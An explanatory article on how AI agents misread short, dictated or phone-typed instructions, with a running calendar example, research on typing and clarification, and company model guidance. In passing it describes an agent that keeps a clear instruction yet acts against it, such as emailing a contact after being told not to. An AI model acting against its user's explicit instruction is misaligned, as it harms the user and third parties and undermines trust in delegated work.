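# Short, dictated and distracted instructions to AI agents, and the risk that they are misread

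## What an agent receives from a user on the move

An AI agent is a system, built around a language model, that carries out requests by taking actions such as sending messages, changing files or buying things. During 2026 the large AI companies made it easy to instruct agents from a phone, by text or voice, so people can give instructions in a few words while doing something else. The agent has to work out what the user wants from those few words before acting. A misreading occurs when the agent takes the instruction to mean something other than what the user meant. It can lead the agent to do the wrong thing or to leave out something it should have done.

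A user walking to the station might say to her phone, "cancel the thing with Sam tomorrow". Her agent can read and change her calendar and send email from her account.

### From intention to tool call

She is thinking of a half-hour call with a client, Sam Ortiz, at three o'clock, one of a weekly series. She wants tomorrow's call cancelled, the rest of the series kept, and a short apology sent to Sam. Her intention is far more detailed than her message, but it is also incomplete. She hasn't thought about whether to offer Sam another time, and would have to decide on the spot if the agent asked.

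Her words convey very little of this. She refers to the call as "thing" and doesn't mention the series or the apology. "Tomorrow" is also ambiguous in a way she would never notice, because it could mean the day of the call or the day the agent should cancel it.

Speech recognition software then turns her speech into text. Engineers usually score it by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This rate doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. If the software writes "Pam" for "Sam" in her six-word instruction, the rate is one in six, about 17%. The rate is the same if it drops "the", which does no harm. If she had said "don't cancel the thing with Sam tomorrow" and the software missed "don't", the rate would be lower, one in seven, but the instruction would mean the opposite. Autocorrect can cause a similar problem in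 typed instructions. "Sma" is obviously a slip, and a model can probably recover the name from it, but not as easily once autocorrect has changed it to "Same" and removed the sign of the error.

The model reads this text together with whatever the harness supplies. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its actions and determines when to ask the user. The model needs a clock from the harness to interpret even "tomorrow". At six in the evening in California, the next day has already begun in UTC, which many servers use, so an agent that took its date from such a server would search the wrong day. Suppose the date is right and the search returns two entries, the call with Sam Ortiz and a lunch with Sam Lee. The model must then choose a target, the object that the action is meant to affect.

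Finally, the model issues a tool call, a structured command that makes other software act. A calendar tool might need the identifier of an event, a choice between one occurrence and the whole series, and a yes or no on notifying the guests. The command must settle each of these, so where her sentence gave no value, the model supplies one or the tool's default applies. The scope of the action can therefore depend on a setting she has never seen. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that a request in ordinary language ends up as a sequence of concrete actions, and that each interpretation of the request may lead to a different sequence.

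An early error can carry through even when every later step works correctly. If dictation software wrongly transcribes a word as "Pam", a model can read the text correctly and issue a valid command to cancel a meeting with Pam. Whether that happens depends on luck. If there is no Pam in tomorrow's calendar, the search returns nothing, and the agent has a clue that something is wrong.

### Four faults

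The things that went wrong along the way belong to different kinds, and a cure for one often does nothing for the others.

| Fault | The message about Sam | What would mend it |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise: what arrives differs from what the user meant to enter | The transcript has "Pam" | Recovering the intended word, from the recording, the context or the user |
| Ambiguity: the words fit two or more readings in the situation | Tomorrow's calendar has two Sams | Choosing between readings that the agent can list |
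| Underspecification: the instruction leaves out something the agent needs in order to act as the user wants | No mention of whether to write to Sam, or what to tell him | Finding the missing information, in past messages or from the user |
| Indirect wording: the form of the sentence differs from the request it makes | "I can't make the thing with Sam tomorrow" | Recognising that a remark is also a request, and which one |

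If a user knows two people named Sam, a better microphone won't help the agent tell which one the user means. A clarifying question can also miss a mistake. An agent that mishears "Sam" as "Pam" might ask a sensible question about the wrong person, such as "Do you want to cancel the whole series of meetings with Pam, or just tomorrow's?"

Researchers don't agree on where ambiguity stops and underspecification starts. In *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks with information removed, a request is ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations, each leading to a different but possibly complete answer. It is underspecified if it lacks critical information without which no one could carry it out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents* treats ambiguity as a property of language itself and underspecification as something that arises between a request and its context. The two papers' definitions classify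 the case of the two Sams differently. It is ambiguous by the definition in *LHAW*, because cancelling either appointment would be a complete action. It is underspecified by the definition in *Safeguarding LLM Agents*, because the problem arose when a second Sam entered the calendar, not from any change in the word "Sam". The *LHAW* distinction is probably more useful to an agent deciding what to do next, because it separates requests where the agent can offer the user a list of options, such as the two Sams, from those where it can't, such as a request to message Sam that leaves out what to tell him.

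The kind of information that is missing also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with parts removed or blurred, compares gaps in the goal (what to do), the context (where to find what the task needs) and the constraints (what to avoid on the way). Gaps in the goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points compared with full instructions. This overstates the harm, because runs in which the agent paused to ask for what it needed count as uncompleted. Gaps in the context mostly added effort, with agents using an average of 66,600 more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and succeeding no more often. Gaps in the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

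That last pattern is the most worrying for a user on the move. An agent can hardly respect a limit that nobody told it about, so the 73 points reflect the effect of stating the limit more than any carelessness by the agents. But the user sees a finished task. For example, her agent may report that it cancelled "the thing with Sam", and she may find out a week later that it cancelled the whole series.

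A listener can hear every word and still misunderstand indirect wording. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) retells a Marx Brothers joke in which Groucho tells Chico, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", and Chico mistakes the introduction for an appointment and asks where he should meet him. An agent with calendar access could make the same mistake and schedule a meeting. "I can't make the thing with Sam tomorrow" is harder still to interpret because it could be a request to cancel, move the call or send apologies, or it could be a complaint.

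All four faults differ from the case in which an agent forgets or disobeys a clear instruction. Suppose the user had said, "cancel tomorrow's three o'clock with Sam Ortiz, this week only, and don't email him", and the agent emailed him anyway. The instruction was clear, but the agent may have lost track of it during a long task, or still had it and acted against it. A read-back, in which the agent states how it understood the request, helps to distinguish these cases from misreadings. If the read-back is right and the action is wrong, the error came after the reading. A count of misreadings should exclude these cases, because neither a clearer message nor a clarifying question would have prevented them.

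### Why people say "the thing with Sam"

The user is not clearly at fault, because her message would be perfectly good between people. The psychologists Clark and Brennan explain why.

They start from common ground, which is what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. A sentence joins the common ground only after the speaker has presented it and the listener has given some evidence of understanding it. In one of their recorded conversations, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She asks "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. They argue that he had spoken the question but hadn't succeeded in asking it until he gave that confirmation. This process, which they call grounding, continues until both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

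"For the purpose at hand" matters in the definition because people demand more certainty when an exact detail matters. A nod is enough in gossip, but customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

Clark and Brennan think people in conversation try to keep down the effort that both sides spend together. They reject the older view that speakers should produce complete, well-formed utterances that a listener can understand at once, because it often takes less effort to say something rough and let the listener help. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had described how this works for references to things and people. The speaker offers a simple noun phrase, and if it falls short, the two of them repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. One recorded exchange closely resembles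 the Sam message. A speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", the listener asks whether the speaker means Joe Wright, and the speaker laughs and agrees. The repair took a second or two, and nobody had to work out a full description.

So "the thing with Sam" is a normal opening offer, from someone who expects to hear "the three o'clock?" if it isn't enough.

How easily people can fix a misunderstanding depends on the medium. On the telephone, each person hears the other as they speak and can break in. With letters and email, the reply comes later, so relying on the other person to fix a misunderstanding takes a lot of time and effort, and Clark and Brennan expect writers to revise before sending instead. Brennan applies the same reasoning to exchanges between people and machines in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*. Of the seven media in Clark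 and Brennan's 1991 chapter, the answering machine is the closest to dictating a task and pocketing the phone. The user talks as she would in conversation, where the listener can ask at once what she meant, but she may not look at the agent's reply for an hour.

A transcript also loses some of the vocal cues that help listeners. Speakers who doubt a name often say it with a rising tone and a short pause, which invites the listener to confirm or correct it. They also break off and restart, and listeners can tell which words they have abandoned. The correction in "Cancel the thing with Pam, no, Sam" is still clear enough in a transcript, but "Cancel the thing with… Sam?" may be transcribed as a plain statement, with no sign that the speaker was unsure.

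The largest change comes when the agent acts at once. In conversation, a listener's reply shows how she understood the speaker, who can then correct any mistake. If the agent responds by emailing the wrong Sam to cancel a lunch, the user learns of the misreading only after the email has gone out. She can put the lunch back in the calendar, but Sam Lee has already read that it is off. An agent can give the user a chance to correct it before it acts by asking a question, reading the instruction back or requesting approval (the user's yes or no to a particular action), though people disagree about when that is worth the interruption.

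Language models don't seem to make up for this on their own. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs of real conversations and found that early failures to establish shared understanding made later ones more likely. It argues that developers train models mainly to follow instructions, so the models get on with the task and do little to check understanding. Most leading models of the time struggled on its benchmark. The study covered chat conversations with models that are now well out of date, so it gives reason to test current agents but doesn't settle how they behave.

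An agent has some advantages over a human listener, since it can search a year of email in seconds and may remember every earlier request. But not everything in the user's calendar is common ground between them. The agent has a record of both Sams, while the user has forgotten about the lunch and believes there is only one, so she worded her request for a listener who believes the same.

### Agents on the phone in 2026

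Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers two ways to direct work on a computer from a phone. Anthropic says Remote Control connects the Claude phone app to a session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on the user's machine. Dispatch is for more general work. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, the user messages Claude from the phone, and Claude works on the desktop computer, using its files, apps and connected services, then reports the outcome without showing every step. Anthropic warns on the same page that a phone message can lead to moved or deleted files, and that mistakes could cascade into actions "difficult or impossible to undo".

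Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel and fill out forms (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026).

OpenAI followed within the month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record the steps:

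- **23 September:** users of ChatGPT's voice mode can work with connected apps by speaking, on the web and on phones.
- **29 September:** dots arrive for subscribers to the more expensive plans. These are always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer.
- **27 October:** ChatGPT can read iCloud mail and update iCloud calendars, including from an iPhone.
- **28 October:** some American subscribers can text their dot as they would a friend.

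By the end of October, someone with an iPhone could change the calendar by saying the sentence about Sam aloud to ChatGPT. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan worldwide, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. That plan costs $20 a month, and a dot can browse, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Use of voice features had nearly doubled since July, according to a November entry in OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes.

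The companies know that short messages are a weak point. Anthropic's *Remote control your computer with Dispatch* advises users to give complete instructions at the start and to include the file path if they know it, to avoid confusion between files with similar names. Its sample message has a little over a hundred words, while the one about Sam has six. The sample contains a slip ("the spreadsheet at in my Sales folder"), which does no harm because the rest of the sentence identifies the file. The user also writes "I think it's called" before the file's name, which signals uncertainty as a rising tone would in speech. Somebody at a desk might well write a message like that, but it is a lot to ask of somebody on the way to a train.

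## Three views: ask first, infer and act, or limit the damage

A user on her way to a train won't write a hundred-word message, and people who build and study agents disagree about how to make up for what her six words leave out. Some think the agent should ask her before it acts. Others think it should infer the most likely meaning and act on it. A third group expects misreadings whatever the agent does, and would rather make them harmless. Most people allow exceptions to their view, so they differ mainly over what an agent should do by default when it isn't sure.

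### Ask first

The argument for asking first is that the user has the information the agent lacks. When tomorrow's calendar shows a call with Sam Ortiz and a lunch with Sam Lee, a more capable model can guess better which Sam she means, but it can't look up the answer. She can answer a question in two seconds, which is a very small burden compared with the harm a wrong guess could do, since Sam Lee may read an email that nobody can take back.

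In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) make this case for agents that use tools, warning that acting too early can cause irreversible mistakes. In their system, a separate model checks the result of each tool call for gaps worth asking the user about. So an agent that follows "ask first" can still do some work before it asks. It can search the calendar and find two Sams, for example, as long as it asks which one is meant before it cancels anything or writes to anyone.

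Asking can also alert the user to a choice she hasn't made yet, such as whether to offer Sam Ortiz another time. If the agent offers him Thursday without asking, it makes that decision for her, even if Thursday is a sensible choice.

An assistant that asks first doesn't have to ask about everything. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably better. They argue that a good request always leaves a lot out, and that problems arise when people leave out the wrong things. Choosing the right question seems to take training. Their trained model got better images with fewer questions, while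 an untrained questioner slightly lowered the success rate in tests by Deng and colleagues.

Asking when unsure helps only if the agent notices that it may have misunderstood. If the user wants to cancel tomorrow's meeting with Sam but the agent receives "Pam", and there is also a meeting with Pam tomorrow, the agent would cancel the wrong meeting without asking.

### Infer and act

People hand over tasks to save attention. If the user has to stop on the pavement, unlock her phone and answer a question, she might as well have opened the calendar and cancelled the call herself. Context usually makes the meaning clear. If tomorrow's calendar has only one Sam in it, the agent doesn't need to ask "Which Sam?", and after a few needless questions she may start ignoring the useful ones.

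*Clarification Budgets* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, recommends that an agent confident enough to act should tell the user what it assumed and make it very easy to correct. A message such as "I cancelled the three o'clock with Sam Ortiz, this week only. Tell me if you meant something else" takes the user almost no effort if the agent was right. The post argues that people's tolerance for wrong guesses depends almost entirely on how easily they can correct them. It also recommends setting the threshold for asking separately for each product, so that software for looking up surgical records asks far more readily than software that suggests songs.

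Some programmers go further and suggest giving the model a rough goal, letting it explore, and fixing what comes back. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) describes this as an idea that keeps coming up in conversations about agents. It has some merit, because it can be easier to object to a result than to answer an abstract question about it in advance. But according to the column, the method takes more work than it appears to, because the user has to review the output, explain what she meant, ask for changes, rerun the tests and then find the next gap.

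Programmers can often fix an agent's wrong code before it does any harm, but an email to the wrong Sam does its damage before anyone can correct it. Stating an assumption protects users only if they read it in time, and someone who dictates a task and then pockets the phone may not.

### Limit the damage

Asking relies on the agent to notice a doubt before it acts, and stating an assumption relies on the user to notice a mistake soon afterwards. Both can miss a misreading like the one about the meeting with Pam. People who want to limit the damage assume that some misreadings will go unnoticed, and they focus on what an agent can do while it is wrong.

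The harness can do much to limit the damage from a misread instruction. It can let the agent save emails as drafts but not send them, or hold each outgoing message for ten minutes. It can also move files to the trash instead of deleting them, and allow changes to one meeting but not to a whole series. These measures are attractive because they don't require the agent to understand the user any better, and some don't require the user to pay attention at the right moment.

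OpenAI asks its models to show some of the same restraint themselves. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what a model should weigh when its actions have side effects: minimising irreversible actions, keeping what it does in proportion to the goal, reducing bad surprises and favouring approaches that it can reverse. OpenAI also points out that the product around the model includes monitoring and policy enforcement, and it argues for several layers of defence. Layers outside the model matter a good deal here, because a model that has misread an instruction may also misjudge how risky its action is. If it wrongly believes the user wants an old folder deleted, it will treat the deletion as routine.

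Limits also get in the way when the agent has understood perfectly. If it can't send email, the apology to Sam Ortiz waits until the evening. OpenAI tells models to balance caution about side effects against finishing the task quickly and effectively. Limits are hardest to apply to the tasks a user on the move most wants help with, such as messages, bookings and purchases. These involve other people, and an undo button often can't reverse all their effects. Requiring the user's approval for each one brings back the interruptions, and people who have to approve too many actions may stop checking them.

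### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Neither company has picked a single view. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has mixed them for some time. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gave an example of a misreading in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It told models to identify actions that depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In March 2026, OpenAI said it expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

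The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, leans further towards inference. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the new text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's idea of what the user wants.

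Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new edition with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and gives more detail. A model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. Context can shape its response but shouldn't override the details of the request. If the request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the readings where it can, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Covering all the readings works for a chatbot, which can answer a question in both senses, but it helps an agent much less. If a user asks an agent to cancel an appointment with Sam and has appointments with two Sams, cancelling both is worse than picking one.

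OpenAI also sets a limit on inference. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be substituting its own judgment for the user's. In OpenAI's example of an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. By that standard, the agent with the Sam message could suggest Thursday to the user but shouldn't offer it to Sam.

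Two smaller changes are relevant to misreadings. OpenAI has moved the principle about controlling side effects from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the "user" level, where an explicit instruction can set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets this, but mentions an assessment by Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that the move makes no practical difference. It could matter when a user is in a hurry, because "Just sort it out" might be permission to skip the precautions or only a sign of impatience. The old edition also separated misunderstood tasks from tasks that the model understood but carried out badly, while the new one groups together all failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would keep the old distinction, which anyone counting misreadings would need.

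Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on judgment than on rules. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. An agent would be reading the Sam message too literally if it deleted the calendar entry and left Sam Ortiz waiting for a call, and too liberally if it ended the whole series because the user had cancelled three weeks in a row. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to find a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or to make choices that are clear and reversible. Anthropic thinks a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. This advice draws on all three views at different points in the same task.

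The models don't always follow this guidance. When OpenAI tested compliance with its whole Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those models are now out of date, and the score covers everything from honesty to violent content, so it gives little idea of how well they handled gaps in instructions. According to Constantin, OpenAI also admitted in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new edition.

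### Weighing a question against a mistake

Words like "as appropriate" leave open when a question is worth asking. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, offered a way to decide in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). When a user opened a message in Outlook, his program LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the result, it did nothing, asked her, or went ahead.

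Horvitz gave each outcome a value, such as acting when the user wanted help or acting when she didn't, and had the program choose the option with the highest expected value. This produces two thresholds for the probability that she wants help. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. The thresholds change with the circumstances because an unwanted action does more harm when, for example, the user is concentrating on something else.

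Horvitz's twelve principles include support for all three views. Pranav and colleagues cite the ones about "uncertainty about a user's goals" and using "dialog to resolve key uncertainties". Another is to minimise the harm from poor guesses. Horvitz also preferred that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it could open the calendar at a likely stretch of days and leave the rest to the user.

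LookOut had to guess whether the user wanted anything at all. An agent that has just received an instruction knows that she does, and only has to choose between acting and asking, which makes the rule simpler. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best reading is wrong, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong reading, *q* the cost of asking, and *a* the chance that the answer settles the matter. Acting on the right reading costs nothing. The expected cost of acting at once is then

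*p* × *C*

If the agent asks, it incurs *q* whatever happens. With probability *a* the answer settles the matter and there is no mistake. Otherwise the agent falls back on its best reading, which is still wrong with probability *p*. So asking costs

*q* + (1 − *a*) × *p* × *C*

Asking is the cheaper choice when this is less than *p* × *C*, which simplifies to

*a* × *p* × *C* > *q*

Pranav and colleagues use a more general version. They define the value of a question as the best outcome the agent can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now. In this simple case, that value is *a* × *p* × *C*, and the agent should ask if it exceeds the burden of asking.

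This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the rule. It measures the user's lost time and trouble in minutes, and counts a wrong action as 30 minutes.

| | *p* | *q* | *a* | Cost of acting at once | Cost of asking at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a desk | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.3 |
| On the move | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 7 |

The agent should ask when the user is at the desk but go ahead when the user is on the move, even though it is then twice as likely to be wrong. The benefit of asking hardly changes, at 2.7 minutes at the desk and 3 on the move, because distraction makes a mistake more likely but a useful answer less likely, and the two effects nearly cancel out. But the burden of the question is four times as great on the move.

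A better option than either is for the agent to draft the cancellation and show it to the user when she is back at her desk. Suppose the delay is a loss of 2 and the question a loss of 1, and she answers as well as she usually does at a desk, so that *a* is 0.9. Her original message is no clearer, so *p* is still 0.2. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.1 × 6, or 3.6, against 6 for acting at once and 7 for asking at once. Drafting is worse than acting at once if the loss from delay is more than 4.4, and a draft is no use if the call starts before she sits down.

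The agent can also treat the parts of a task differently. Removing the call from the calendar without notifying anyone might have a *C* of only 5, because she can put it back. While she is on the move, the expected loss is 1 if the agent removes it at once and 4.5 if it asks first. The email to Sam might have a *C* of 60. The expected loss is then 12 for sending it at once, 10 for asking first and 4.2 for holding it as a draft. A sensible agent would remove the calendar entry and hold the email.

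The rule ignores the harm a user's wrong answer can do. A user who is half listening might say "yes" to the wrong Sam when the agent had the right one. If that happens with one in twenty correct readings, it adds another 1.2 minutes to the time lost by asking on the move. The rule also depends on the agent's estimate of *p*. An agent that has received "Pam" and found a meeting with her would put *p* close to zero, so under the formula it would go ahead.

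### Where the views part

Supporters of all three views could accept this formula and still disagree, because they would put different numbers into it.

They need to know how far being on the move raises *p*. If the other figures for the user on the move stay the same, asking at once beats acting at once only when *p* is above about 27%. If short messages and distraction raise the chance of a misreading only from 10% to 12%, an agent should mostly avoid interrupting her. The size of the increase depends partly on how well models recover from typing errors and misheard words. If they recover from nearly all of them, most of the remaining risk comes from what people leave out.

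The formula assumes that an agent notices when it is unsure, but real agents may fill a gap in the instructions without noticing it, or ask about trivial details. If they rarely notice gaps, telling them to ask when unsure will achieve little, and the case for limiting the damage gets stronger.

For the user on the move, asking at once would be better than acting at once if her answers settled the matter more than two-thirds of the time, or if a question took her less than 3 minutes. The case for asking first therefore depends on evidence that busy people answer well, or that agents can ask questions that take very little attention, such as a choice between two names.

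Safeguards may or may not lower *C*, the harm from a mistake. If an undo button cut *C* from 30 to 6, the expected loss at the desk would be 0.6 from acting at once and 1.06 from asking, so even there asking wouldn't be worthwhile. Good safeguards therefore strengthen the case for inferring and acting. But if the undo option expires after ten minutes and the user doesn't look at her phone for an hour, *C* is still 30.

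## Do phone keyboards make people leave more out?

People type more slowly on phones than on computers, leave about twice as many errors uncorrected, and usually write less. The evidence is less clear on whether they leave out words an agent needs, because most of it comes from reviews, emails and posts that people wrote for each other.

### Typing speed and errors

*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) analysed a typing test in which 37,370 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences on a phone. On average they typed 36.2 words a minute, with five characters counted as a word, and left 2.3% of characters wrong. In an earlier desktop study using the same method, people typed about 15 words a minute faster and left 1.17% wrong. The phone users had more to fix but pressed backspace less often, 1.89 times a sentence against 2.29, and Palin and colleagues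 suggest this is because corrections take more effort on a phone.

At these averages, typing the 34 characters of "cancel the thing with Sam tomorrow" takes 11 seconds on a phone, with 0.8 wrong characters, and 8 seconds at a desk, with 0.4. The three-second difference gives people little reason to leave anything out. But Anthropic's sample message of about 100 words would take about 50 seconds longer on a phone, so the keyboard gives people more reason to shorten a long instruction than a short one.

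The volunteers came from a typing-test website and their average age was 24, so they may not be typical. A smaller sample that matched the American population in age and gender had nearly the same typing averages. People in their fifties typed about 26 words a minute, and teenagers typed about 40.

A copying test can't show what people choose to say. Each sentence stayed on the screen while the volunteers typed it, and anyone who shortened it would have scored badly for accuracy. Researchers use copying because it separates typing speed from the time it takes to think of words. Outside a test, people who find typing tedious can write less.

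People who used only autocorrect typed 43.4 words a minute, compared with 34.8 for those with no typing aids and 32.8 for those who only picked words from a prediction list. Choosing from a list takes attention away from the keys, which may explain why that group was slowest. The evidence that autocorrect users type faster is weaker. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the matched American sample, and when Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, looked only at users of Google's keyboard in the same data, those with autocorrect were slower. People with autocorrect also didn't leave fewer errors, at 2.4% against 2.3% for those with no aids.

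### How autocorrect hides a slip

Autocorrect can hide a slip, as when it changes "Sma" to "Same". *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017) explains how a Google keyboard decides to replace a word. For each tap, the software estimates how likely it is that the user was aiming at each key, given where her finger landed. It combines this with a language model's estimate of how likely each word is to follow the previous ones. It also keeps a "literal" version, made up of the letters on the keys she touched. If the best candidate scores sufficiently higher than the literal version when she presses the space bar, the keyboard replaces what she typed.

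Autocorrect usually helps, since people get about 8 to 9% of letters wrong on a touchscreen before any correction. But it can also change a word that was right. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of "you're far" becoming "you're fat", because R is next to T and the language model may rate the second phrase as more likely. They made the software less likely to change valid words, and had it revise a word based on the next one, so that "food luck" becomes "good luck". When they tested it on people who typed quickly and didn't fix their mistakes, about 5% of the words were still wrong. Current keyboards may well do better.

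Suppose the user means "Sam" but hits N instead of M and types "San". Both "Sam" and "Dan" are one neighbouring key away from "San", so an agent that received "San" would have a reason to consider both names. If the keyboard changes "San" to "Dan", the agent no longer has that reason to consider "Sam".

A wrong word chosen by the keyboard also tends to look right, because the keyboard chose it partly for how well it fits the sentence, and an agent would check for errors in much the same way. Keyboards can also learn from a user's contacts and past messages. That helps them get names right, but it makes a wrong name more likely to belong to someone the user knows, who may well be in the user's calendar too.

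For an agent, then, a plain misspelling is usually safer than a real but wrong word, but the error rates above don't reflect this. They count the letters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to restore the original, so typing "Sma" for "Sam" counts as two errors and typing "Same" counts as one.

The user might still notice the wrong word before she sends the message. Shi and colleagues built a computer model of phone typing that includes slips of the finger, lapses of memory and a failure to see errors while rereading. It sets the chance of missing an error at

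*p*₀ × e^(−*T*)

where *T* is the time spent checking and *p*₀ is the chance of missing the error if she barely looks. This is a modelling assumption, based on research that links the speed of proofreading to its accuracy, but it is a plausible one, and it is bad news for anyone in a hurry. Shi and colleagues say that their model doesn't yet fully cover autocorrect. For example, people sometimes hit the space bar by accident in the middle of a word and trigger a replacement they never wanted.

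As a remedy, the phone could send the agent both the literal text and the corrected text. The agent could then see that "Dan" was originally "San".

### What phone users leave out of reviews

The most detailed evidence on what people leave out comes mainly from restaurant reviews. Melumad, Inman and Pham (2019), in *Selectively Emotional*, argue that the small screen and keyboard of a phone make people write less, and that writing less makes them focus on the gist. In a review, the gist is largely how the writer felt, so the researchers expected phone reviews to contain more emotional words and fewer details.

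To measure detail, they used software that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a human judge would call a text specific. Texts of the same length can score very differently. Of two 25-word reviews they show, one praises the service, food and atmosphere and scores 0.03, while the other mentions the wharf, a stroller and the lunch rush and scores 0.89.

| Study by Melumad and colleagues | Average words, phone and computer | Specificity, phone and computer |
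|---|---|---|
| 61,642 TripAdvisor reviews | 70 and 92 | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Experiment: 68 students review their last meal in a dining hall | 23 and 40 | 0.10 and 0.19 |
| Experiment: 134 people write exactly 20 or exactly 40 words | Fixed | 0.07 for short reviews and 0.08 for long ones, on both devices together |
| Experiment: 119 people review a good, bad or recent meal | Shorter on phones | No significant difference |
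| 70,027 tweets about popular culture | 15 and 17 | 0.47 and 0.60 |

The evidence that people write less on phones is convincing. Phone reviews on TripAdvisor were 24% shorter, but that could be because people with little to say use their phones. The dining-hall experiment rules this out, because researchers assigned students to a device at random and the phone reviews were still 41% shorter.

Phone users also used more emotional words, except when the researchers fixed the length of the reviews. Short reviews then had more emotional words than long ones, whichever device people used. This suggests that phones change what people write mostly by making them write less, so someone who wrote an equally short message at a desk might leave out just as much.

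The evidence that phone users drop details is weaker. Human readers rated nearly 10,000 of the TripAdvisor reviews for specificity on a seven-point scale, and phone reviews scored only slightly lower than computer reviews (3.41 versus 3.54). The difference was not statistically significant when the researchers included incomplete and suspiciously fast responses. Specificity fell by almost half in the dining-hall experiment, but with only 68 people, that could be chance (p = 0.07). The gap was larger for tweets, but the researchers estimated that only about an eighth of it was due to phone tweets being shorter. Perhaps the rest arose because different kinds of people, or more companies, tweet from computers.

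### From reviews to instructions

Phone keyboards could have a smaller effect on instructions than on reviews. Leaving the date out of an instruction may get the wrong meeting cancelled, so a user has a stronger reason to include it than a reviewer has to include the price in a restaurant review, which is still a review without it. An agent can also look up some of what its user leaves out, while reviewers write for strangers.

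But the details that do get lost could matter more. A phone user will probably keep the action and its target, such as "cancel" and "Sam", but may be more willing to drop a limit such as "this week only". Dropping a limit is dangerous because agents in the *AM-Bench* tests usually broke constraints they hadn't been told about, yet finished the task almost as often as when they had been told. This is a guess about what people drop first, and some of the lost words may only be "please" and "could you".

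In *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered emails on their phones after reading a short briefing on what their replies had to contain. For an email about a school reunion, for example, the briefing mentioned a date when they weren't available. People who typed by hand missed a key point in 13% of replies, although they could reopen the briefing at any time. The experiment had no desktop group, so the phone may not have caused these omissions.

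People still left out key points when they used AI writing tools. When AI drafted the whole reply, 18% of replies missed a key point, compared with 23% when it suggested answers to individual sentences. Among full replies generated without any input from the person, 49% missed one. The researchers thought most of the deficient replies would have been believable. A phone feature that expands a few words into a polished instruction could hide gaps from an agent in the same way.

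### Message length by device

Posts and emails are also shorter on phones. Pelleg, Yom-Tov and Gabrilovich (2015), in *On the Effect of Human-Computer Interfaces on Language Expression*, compared about 1.8 million posts on Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site. Posts averaged 28 words on phones and 39 on computers. Phone users included less than a fifth as many links per post, perhaps because they would have had to switch apps to fetch them. That could be a problem for agents, because a link or file path identifies a target exactly, and a phone user may describe the file from memory instead.

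*Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (Gligorić et al., 2022) found that when Twitter raised its character limit, many computer users filled their tweets up to the new limit, but there was little of this on phones. More space alone may therefore not be enough to make phone users write more.

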